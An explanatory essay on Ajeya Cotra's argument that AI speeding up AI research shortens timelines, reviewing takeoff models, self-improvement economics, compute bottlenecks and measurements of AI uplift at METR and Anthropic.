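# Ajeya Cotra's "AIs accelerating AI research" and the shortening of AI timelines

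## What Cotra argued in 2023

In the short essay *AIs accelerating AI research* (2023), Ajeya Cotra argued that AI systems would begin to speed up AI research well before any system could do all of it. People who had assumed that only humans would do this research should therefore shorten their AI timelines, meaning their forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability.

Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave out about $350 million in grants in 2021. Her best-known work, the 2020 Biological Anchors report, compared neural networks with the human brain to forecast when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world. In late March 2023 she said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that she had since come to find very large changes soon more plausible. By the time Rob Wiblin published an interview with her recorded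 in October 2025, she had moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The essay appeared on *Planned Obsolescence*, a new blog that Cotra wrote with the journalist Kelsey Piper. In their launch announcement, *New blog*, they said that much of their thinking was unwritten or buried in long technical reports, and that they wanted to reach readers beyond the forums where such reports circulate. For that reason, the essay describes a mechanism in words, without a model, and several of its most specific statements are in the footnotes.

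### From two phases to a feedback loop

Cotra set out to revise an idea that goes back to 1965, when the early computer scientist I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The usual term today is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

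Cotra observed that this account, like most popular ones since, begins once the superintelligence exists. It suggests two phases. In the first, humans do all the AI research and progress is steady, so forecasters can roughly extrapolate from past rates. In the second, a superintelligence does all the research, and years of progress may fit into days or weeks because slow human researchers no longer limit the pace. She thought this picture was "probably too all-or-nothing".

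In her alternative, automation happens gradually. At first, human researchers do almost all the work but delegate a small fraction to large language models, which makes the next generation of models somewhat easier to design and train. That generation can handle harder and more varied tasks, so researchers delegate more to it and get a bigger boost. The cycle then repeats faster, with researchers delegating whatever they productively can in each round. If it runs for enough rounds without meeting a fundamental obstacle, AI systems end up doing all the work of designing better AI systems. A research community made up entirely of AIs could then continue the cycle at an inhuman pace.

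The end state resembles Good's, though Cotra noted that the superintelligence might consist of many systems rather than one machine. In Good's account, the explosion begins only once superintelligence arrives, whereas in Cotra's, lesser models have already made the field much faster by then. A forecaster who extrapolates from past rates would therefore go wrong much earlier under her account than under the two-phase picture, where the error would come only at the very end.

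She added in a footnote that extrapolating from recent progress can mislead even if humans do all the research, because investment in AI brings in more researchers, which speeds up progress. Any test of her argument therefore has to separate the effect of AI help from the effect of more money and people, since both could make progress faster after 2023.

### The evidence in April 2023

The models of the day could do only part of a researcher's job. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before, could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs. But Cotra told 80,000 Hours that models' unreliability limited how much people could delegate to them. A person fills in a web form or clicks the right button with around 99.99% accuracy, and signing up for an online service might take 20 such steps. Models were 80 or 90% accurate on many kinds of task, including some that impress people.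 If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the sequence, a model with 90% accuracy per step completes all 20 steps about 12% of the time, and a model with 80% accuracy does so about 1% of the time. A person would almost always succeed.

In 2023, researchers therefore mostly delegated short tasks that they could check before going on. Cotra thought it was an open question whether anyone could get such models to complete a software project that takes a human three days. Depending on the answer, she thought AI that transforms the world might be a few years away, or 15 years or more. The feedback loop depends on the same question, because each generation of models can take over more of the research only if it can complete longer tasks.

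Cotra supported her claim that the loop might already be starting with anecdotes. Several machine-learning researchers she knew were delegating simple tasks to language models and said this made them meaningfully more productive. When ChatGPT went down for six hours, one of them put off all coding until it came back. The researcher clearly preferred to code with the tool, but the story doesn't establish how much faster the coding went. The outage may also have done little harm, since the researcher did other useful work in the meantime. Cotra labelled the evidence anecdotal, made her argument conditional on its holding "more broadly", and wrote in a footnote that she would love to see more systematic data.

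In the comments under her post, a reader named Sanjay made a first attempt at providing data, citing a recent survey he or she had run of about 100 IT workers, who estimated that AI tools could make coding twice as fast. Sanjay warned against trusting the survey too far. Another reader then asked how faster coding was supposed to lead to faster AI, and Sanjay admitted to not having thought hard about it.

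The distinction between labour uplift and progress speed-up matters for all later measurements. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' useful work. Progress speed-up is the factor by which AI abilities improve faster than at a stated earlier rate. Both differ from coding speed. Suppose coding fills two fifths of a researcher's week. Doubling coding speed frees one fifth of the week, and if the researcher spreads the saved time over the whole job, output rises by a quarter, which is a labour uplift of 1.25. The progress speed-up may be smaller if experiments have to wait for computing power.

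### Why AI might differ from a calculator

Cotra raised an objection to her own argument. Calculators, search engines and better programming languages all made researchers more productive without setting off explosive progress, so language models might not either.

The objection is stronger than its brief mention in a footnote suggests. Researchers were already using the older tools during the years from which forecasters extrapolate, so the historical rate of progress includes their effect. A new tool that helps about as much as the earlier ones did would only sustain that rate, and it would have to help more to raise it.

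Cotra replied that machine-learning models could bring bigger and broader gains than other tools, and that the gains could keep growing "massively" with each jump in scale. The point about breadth is sound. In the illustration above, even a tool that made coding instantaneous would raise the researcher's output by only two thirds, because the other three fifths of the week's work would take as long as before. A model that also proposes experiments and diagnoses failures can speed up more of that work, so the limit on its gains is higher, and it rises with each new kind of task the model can do.

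Her point about growth is less secure. Calculators don't improve because mathematicians use them, whereas a language model can help build its successor, but this kind of feedback is older than language models. Programmers use compilers to write better compilers, and engineers design computer chips on computers. Progress stayed fairly steady through decades of such feedback. Her reply also omits the possibility that each generation of AI is harder to produce than the last, in which case AI's help has to grow faster than the difficulty for progress to accelerate. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) made this their central problem. They concluded from empirical evidence that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns, though not that they necessarily would, once AI automates AI research, which is a later stage than the one Cotra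 was describing.

In a hypothetical example, human researchers working alone need two years to build the next generation of models, and each later generation takes 50% more work than the one before. Four generations then take 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75 years, or a little over 16 in total. If AI helps raise the researchers' output by a quarter with each new generation, the four generations take 2, 2.4, 2.9 and 3.5 years, or just under 11 in total. AI saves more than five years, although each generation still takes longer than the one before.

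Cotra's advice to expect milestones sooner rests on a weaker assumption than her picture of rounds that go "faster and faster". Milestones would come sooner if AI added anything to what humans would have done by themselves, but the rounds would keep speeding up only if AI's help grew faster than the difficulty of the problems.

### Before and after full automation

One of the essay's two claims about speed is that AI will accelerate AI research before it can do all of it. Cotra gave no figure for this acceleration. She asked how much of it would come before full automation and how much after, called the question very complicated, and referred readers to a report on takeoff speed by her colleague Tom Davidson. Takeoff speed here means how long AI takes to go from its 2023 abilities to abilities that make humans obsolete. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that in his main scenario, AI would first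 make AI researchers perhaps five times as productive, and AI that could do their whole jobs would follow not long after.

Cotra also expected the "obsolescence regime", her name for a world in which AI has made human work and decisions uncompetitive, to follow soon after full automation. In a footnote, she guessed that it would take less than a year. Her first post on the blog had described the regime as a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions.

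The essay does not argue for the guess, but a companion post on the blog, "Continuous doesn't mean slow", gives a reason for it. According to the summary in the blog's audio feed, *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, by Cotra and Piper, a laboratory that trains AI able to fully replace its human employees could multiply its workforce 100,000 times. If those AIs did AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Such growth is possible because software can be copied, so each additional worker requires more computing power but no new education. The same figure appears in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which predicts that a leading laboratory with a few hundred researchers and engineers will run many millions of automated ones on its computers.

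The companion post's title makes the point that a process like Cotra's loop can be fast without a sudden jump, which readers could easily miss. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such a process to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher or lower than the point a millimetre away.

But a workforce 100,000 times larger does not make progress 100,000 times faster. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a September 2023 talk, Davidson suggested that full automation might speed up software progress perhaps tenfold. Software progress means better algorithms and training methods, which get more ability from the same computing power, and he guessed that it had driven about half of all AI progress in the previous five years. If both guesses are right, the first year after full automation would bring ten years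 of software progress and one ordinary year of growth in computing power, which together equal about five and a half years of AI progress at the old overall rate. Davidson also warned that diminishing returns and other bottlenecks might prevent the speed-up altogether.

Even if vastly superhuman systems arrived within the year, the obsolescence regime would not begin until people and firms handed over their work and decisions to those systems, which may take time that no amount of research can shorten. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation between Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, Cotra discussed Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. Developers of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent have to test it in real conditions and wait for it to fail in ways it can learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.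 The companion post's argument applies best to work done entirely on computers, so it supports a guess of under a year to superintelligence better than one of under a year to obsolescence.

A reader can accept one of Cotra's claims without the other. AI might double the pace of research for a decade and then run into bottlenecks at full automation, or it might help little until a later model automates all of it. The claims also interact, because a slower takeoff would leave room for more acceleration before full automation, as Cotra noted in a later post.

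### What the argument does to a forecast

Cotra advised that major milestones may come sooner than people guess and then go by faster than they guess. Her example was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and she applied the same reasoning to the obsolescence regime. To illustrate both points with invented figures, suppose a goal is ten years of research away at the old pace, with a milestone after every two years' worth of research, and AI help makes research faster after each milestone.

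| Block of research | Pace (old pace = 1) | Years the block takes | Milestone date at the old pace | Milestone date with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | year 2 | year 2 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.6 | year 4 | year 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.25 | year 6 | year 4.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | year 8 | year 5.9 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.67 | year 10 | year 6.5 |

The world reaches the goal after about 6.5 years instead of ten. The gap between milestones shrinks from two years to eight months, so the last ones seem to come quickly. Two thirds of the time saved comes from the last two blocks. Someone who checked the forecast at the second milestone would see that it came less than five months early, and might reasonably conclude that AI help made little difference.

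Cotra limited this advice to people who had been picturing human researchers doing all the work. Anyone whose forecast already allows for AI help would count it twice by adjusting again. In the example, AI help shortens the wait by a factor of about 1.5. A forecaster who had correctly arrived at 6.5 years and then divided by 1.5 again would expect the goal in a little over four years, which is more than two years too early.

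It can be hard to tell whether a forecast already includes AI help. Many people forecast AI timelines by extending recent trends, which may reflect some AI help even if nobody deliberately included it. Suppose a forecaster at the third milestone measures the pace of the block just finished, which is 1.6 times the old pace. The remaining research would take four years at the old pace, so the forecaster predicts two and a half years. The true answer in the example is 1.67 years. The forecaster has counted AI's current help but not its further growth, and should move the date ten months earlier. Applying the full correction meant for a human-only forecast would move it too far.

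## Economic models of the feedback loop

Cotra's best-known forecast, the Bio Anchors report, left out the mechanism she described in 2023, in which AIs accelerate AI research. The report combined three quantities: the computing power needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, and the rate at which training runs grow. Tom Davidson explained in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that the report assumed steady exponential improvement in both algorithms and hardware, so it did not account for AI speeding up either one.

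*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) made two major changes. In its model, progress responds to research spending, which rises as AI becomes more valuable, and AI does part of the research before it can do all of it.

### Davidson's model

Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority.

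He treated takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to train the more capable AI, where

effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent.

The three factors multiply, so doubling each of them raises effective compute eightfold.

His best guess was that the more capable AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the less capable one, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. One argument for a small gap is that human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, which perhaps couldn't do 20% of cognitive tasks, and a model three times larger takes only about ten times as much computing power to train. An argument for a large gap is that machines often take over tasks by methods that don't bring full automation much closer. They may have automated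 more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment alone | 8 |
| Full model, human investment alone | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 |
| Median across all uncertain inputs | 2.9 |

The two middle rows isolate the effect of automation. Automation cuts the time needed to cross the 10,000-fold gap from 12 years to five, making takeoff about 2.4 times as fast. Effective compute grows more than sixfold each year instead of slightly more than doubling. Only part of this speedup comes from Cotra's loop, because the AI in Davidson's model also speeds up hardware research and enlarges the economy, which raises spending on training.

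The speedup from automation starts small and grows as more tasks are automated. Davidson estimated that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% makes it about 1.8 times as fast. The time saved would by itself give similar speedups of 1.25 and 1.67 times.

The median in the last row is lower than five years for two reasons. If AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, is easy to train, the gap before it can't be very large. AI research may also be easier to automate than other work, in which case AI will already be doing much of it by the time takeoff begins. For the same reason, takeoff starts earlier and takes longer when measured on tasks in AI software and hardware research, with a median of 4.3 years from 20% to 100%. This measure is closer to Cotra's argument.

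Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors method gave with the same assumptions about training requirements. AI help accounts for only part of the difference, because he also allowed for more spending on the largest training run and for the possibility that developers could reach full automation sooner by using enormous amounts of computing power to run their models.

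A model like this can show what follows from its assumptions and which of them matter most. Davidson's median assumption was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. Lowering it to 10³¹ raised his probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year from about 25% to about 40%. But the model can't show whether its assumptions are true. It leaves out both data as an input and the delays in putting new systems to use, and nobody had checked its calculated speed-up from automation against a working laboratory.

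### When the loop sustains itself

In Davidson's model, people keep adding money and chips throughout takeoff. Later work addresses the narrower question of whether software progress keeps getting faster or fades if AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Cotra's picture of ever-faster rounds depends on the answer.

Economists can express the answer as a single number, r = λα/β. The three parameters have the following meanings:

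- λ reflects losses from parallel work. Doubling research effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, which is less than two if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.
- α is the payoff to labour at fixed compute. Doubling the number of researchers, with no more computing power for experiments, multiplies research effort by 2^α.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of software divides the rate of progress from a given effort by 2^β.

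Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of software also doubles the workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The larger workforce multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(λα), while the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter and the loop sustains itself if r is above 1, but they get longer if r is below 1. The table shows both cases with β = 1 and a first doubling that takes one month.

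| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 9 days | 5.8 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 6.5 months | 30 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, so ten doublings would take five years at that pace. The fading loop in the last row still completes them in half that time, because full automation makes it start so fast. When r is below 1, progress can't accelerate endlessly, but it can still be very rapid for a few years.

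Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic but exaggerates how sharply the pace changes in a self-sustaining loop. With losses from parallel work and a fixed stock of chips, λα would normally be below 1, so r can exceed 1 only if β is smaller than λα. With β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the previous one when r is 1.2, and 1.11 times as long when r is 0.7. In Eth and Davidson's example, each doubling takes 35% longer than the previous one when r is 0.7, because they in effect set λα to 1 and let β vary. The threshold is r = 1 in every version.

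Fast progress is not evidence that the loop has passed this threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as r does. In its simplest model, more productive human researchers speed up progress without making the loop any more self-sustaining, and a loop can become self-sustaining before anyone sees an acceleration. In November, AP (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That estimate therefore does not show whether the loop has become self-sustaining.

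### Estimates of the loop's strength

Before AI automates research, researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency doubles three times while cumulative research doubles twice, r is 1.5.

Eth and Davidson collected such estimates from several fields, most of them by the research group Epoch AI. For image recognition, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of around 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

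Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures upwards, because the estimates mostly measure how little computing power a system needs to learn a known task, and miss both new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. They thought that correcting for each omission might raise the figures by up to a factor of two, and settled on a range of 1 to 4. Because all the data come from years when computing power was growing, they cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. The threshold lies well inside that range, and the adjustments are judgements. The evidence supports their cautious conclusion that a self-sustaining loop is "at least decently likely", but not a much stronger one.

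Nine economists took a different approach in 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked at the strength of the loop while humans still do much of the research. They multiplied three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. They estimated that both were tripling each year, which gives a return of 1.
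2. The gain in AI ability from better algorithms. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points.
3. The gain in research effort from more capable AI. This is the least certain of the three, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

The threshold is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. The economists compared this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, after models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That works out to 9% a point, which is below the threshold even though the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort roughly tenfold.

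The gap between 9% and 15% depends heavily on the return to research. The paper also lists an estimate that the efficiency of the whole training process improves tenfold each year. If that is right and research inputs only triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% figure. But research inputs may be growing faster than the economists assumed, which would push the threshold back up. The 9% figure is also an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful help to being very useful, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones.

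Two of the nine, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, described the calibration in a METR note from July 2026 as "very loose" and a first draft. They thought none of the reasons to expect the loop to fade was overwhelming, and wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

The paper describes two ways in which an acceleration could be limited. First, AI might improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on. Code that already runs at half its maximum possible speed can get only twice as fast, after which progress depends on the parts that AI hasn't improved. Growth would speed up for a while and then slow down. Second, AI might get better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as making training code more efficient, without improving as quickly at the wider range of work that matters to the economy. That would speed up AI research but do much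 less to bring forward the obsolescence regime.

There is some evidence that AI agents doing research exhaust easy ideas quickly. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. The experiment covers one well-studied problem and the agents of mid-2026, but it shows that adding more copies of the same AI is not the same as adding more human researchers.

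### The compute bottleneck

The most serious objection to a self-sustaining loop is that AI researchers learn what works by training models, which takes computing power. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but the number of chips stays the same, the added researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when two inputs are useful only in combination and high when more of one can make up for less of the other. The table illustrates a case in which labour and computing power start equally important and only labour grows.

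| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding labour can at most double research effort. The return to labour, α, starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.09 once labour has grown tenfold, and r falls with it. A loop could therefore pass the test at first and stall soon afterwards. With an elasticity of 2, α rises as labour grows, and the bottleneck never becomes severe.

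Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that if a company readily shifts its spending towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. They fitted two versions of the model, but the later paper, which they co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

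The strength of the main reply also depends on how that uncertainty is resolved. Eth and Davidson pointed out that with better software, the same experiment takes less computing power. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them could run experiments of that size. In that case, doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of experiments and the number of automated researchers, so it hardly matters whether researchers can substitute for experiments. But if researchers learn enough only from experiments that use, say, a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run, a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of those experiments, however good the software gets.

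Eth and Davidson argued that small experiments can be informative, noting that OpenAI had predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They also argued that plentiful AI labour would get more out of each experiment by catching bugs beforehand and stopping runs as soon as the result is clear. They added that research could move towards methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts. These replies suggest ways to raise α but don't show that it would stay high while the workforce grew a thousandfold. Predicting how a known design will perform at a larger scale, as OpenAI did, is also easier than finding out which new design will work there.

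Many algorithms also help more in large training runs than in small ones. Past growth in computing power would therefore have made new algorithms look better than they would have on fixed hardware, which inflates r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepted the point but guessed that the bias is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months and computing power grows little in that time. In his invented example, a year's algorithmic gain is about 3.3-fold when measured in the usual way and 2.5-fold with computing power held constant. A correction of that size would lower r by about a quarter, enough to take a value of 1.2 below the threshold. His defence applies to companies' internal measurements, but most published estimates of r come from data that span many years.

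Cunningham and colleagues also suggested how algorithms might keep improving if computing power stopped growing. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a fixed scale, as university laboratories with few chips already do.

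In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms had dominated the growth of AI abilities in recent years. The paper also reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These findings seem at first to weaken the objection, since large advances evidently don't require ever-larger training runs.

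But the bottleneck concerns the computing power used for research, most of which goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures are equally consistent with clever researchers being able to do without more chips and with algorithms having improved because companies ran many more experiments each year.

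Labour and computing power have grown together for a decade, so their effects are hard to separate using historical data. A company could test them most cleanly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing the teams' progress, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative, which is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both.

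## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

In 2023 Cotra had only anecdotes about researchers working faster with AI. Since then, researchers have timed developers working with and without AI, surveyed staff, and examined one company's internal records. The trials and surveys give evidence about labour uplift, while the company's records give evidence about progress speed-up, which is normally smaller. A fourfold result from a survey and a twofold result from a company's records can therefore both be right.

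### Randomised trials

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Allowing AI increased the time tasks took by 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that the developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown applies only to the tools of early 2025, but the gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement remains a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up.

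METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when using AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The new developers took 4% less time, which makes them 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the developers who expected AI to help them most did not take part. More developers than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

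Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI halves the total time, from 80 hours to 40. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured speed-up will be only 1.1x.

The size of this bias is unknown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyzes the data with deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers, which raise the overall speed-up from 6% to about 20%. METR (2026) also tried to find an upper limit on the speed-up, using records of its own staff's sessions with a coding agent. For seven people in January 2026, the agent reduced the time needed for the tasks they used it on by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher who did the analysis believed that their true gain in productivity was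 substantially lower.

Even a trial without these problems would measure how quickly open-source developers finish coding tasks, which is only one part of labour uplift in AI research. The method also works less well as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. Developers who run several agents at once also have trouble saying how long a task took.

### Surveys of staff

Surveys avoid that problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. They are also cheap to run inside AI companies. Their weakness is that respondents have to imagine how much they would have done without AI.

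Survey estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. People use AI to build things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard for their data. Building these by hand would have taken many more hours, but the results wouldn't have been worth that time. The increase in value is therefore closer to labour uplift than the increase in speed is.

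Even so, some answers were probably exaggerated. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported lower gains than any other group.

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as without any AI. The question was about projects that staff would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some of the extra projects, such as dashboards, that they took on because of AI. Anthropic published the figure in April and said it expected the true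 uplift to be "somewhat lower". By the autumn, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) was citing informal reports from Anthropic staff of an uplift of about 12 times. Those reports are weaker evidence than the poll, which had a known question and number of respondents.

In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's use of surveys, mainly an earlier one for Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and relied on their answers to argue that the model could not automate AI research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected to the small sample and to wording that told staff the survey would help rule out a dangerous level of ability. The lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%", which covers everything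 from impossible to nearly even odds. Anthropic had also sent follow-up messages only to the five people whose answers suggested higher risk.

These flaws would make AI look less capable, so they are no reason to think the fourfold figure is too high. However, METR's more general doubt that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work applies to that figure too. The evaluators also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration before that point, as Cotra had argued three years earlier.

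Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what would follow if the fourfold figure were literally true. He counted the uplift as fourfold only if Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having all its technical staff think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast without it.

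He then converted labour uplift into a speed-up of overall AI progress. He guessed that the speed of algorithmic progress grows with labour uplift to the power 0.55, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A fourfold uplift would therefore make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. He estimated that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The overall speed-up is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75.

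Kwa estimated labour uplift from output rather than opinion. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as they did before AI agents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model gives an uplift of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This estimate hardly changes with how well extra code can substitute for other work. It assumes that the code is as useful as before, but developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote more lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

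The table applies Greenblatt's conversion to each estimate.

| Estimate | Labour uplift | Implied progress speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own guess, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's estimate from code output, spring 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Informal reports by Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 12 | 2.9 |

Greenblatt was unsure of the exponent and also found values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 or 2.1.

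In April, he thought a true fourfold uplift very unlikely but said it would radically shorten his AI timelines. His median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding, a lower bar than full automation of AI research, would fall from four years to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already more capable than he had thought, and less from expecting faster progress afterwards.

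### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement of how much AI speeds up AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data on compute and headcount helped them separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and people.

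The main public result is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this was because Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

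METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published figures also mostly cover tasks with clear goals and answers, and may not hold for work such as choosing which experiments to run.

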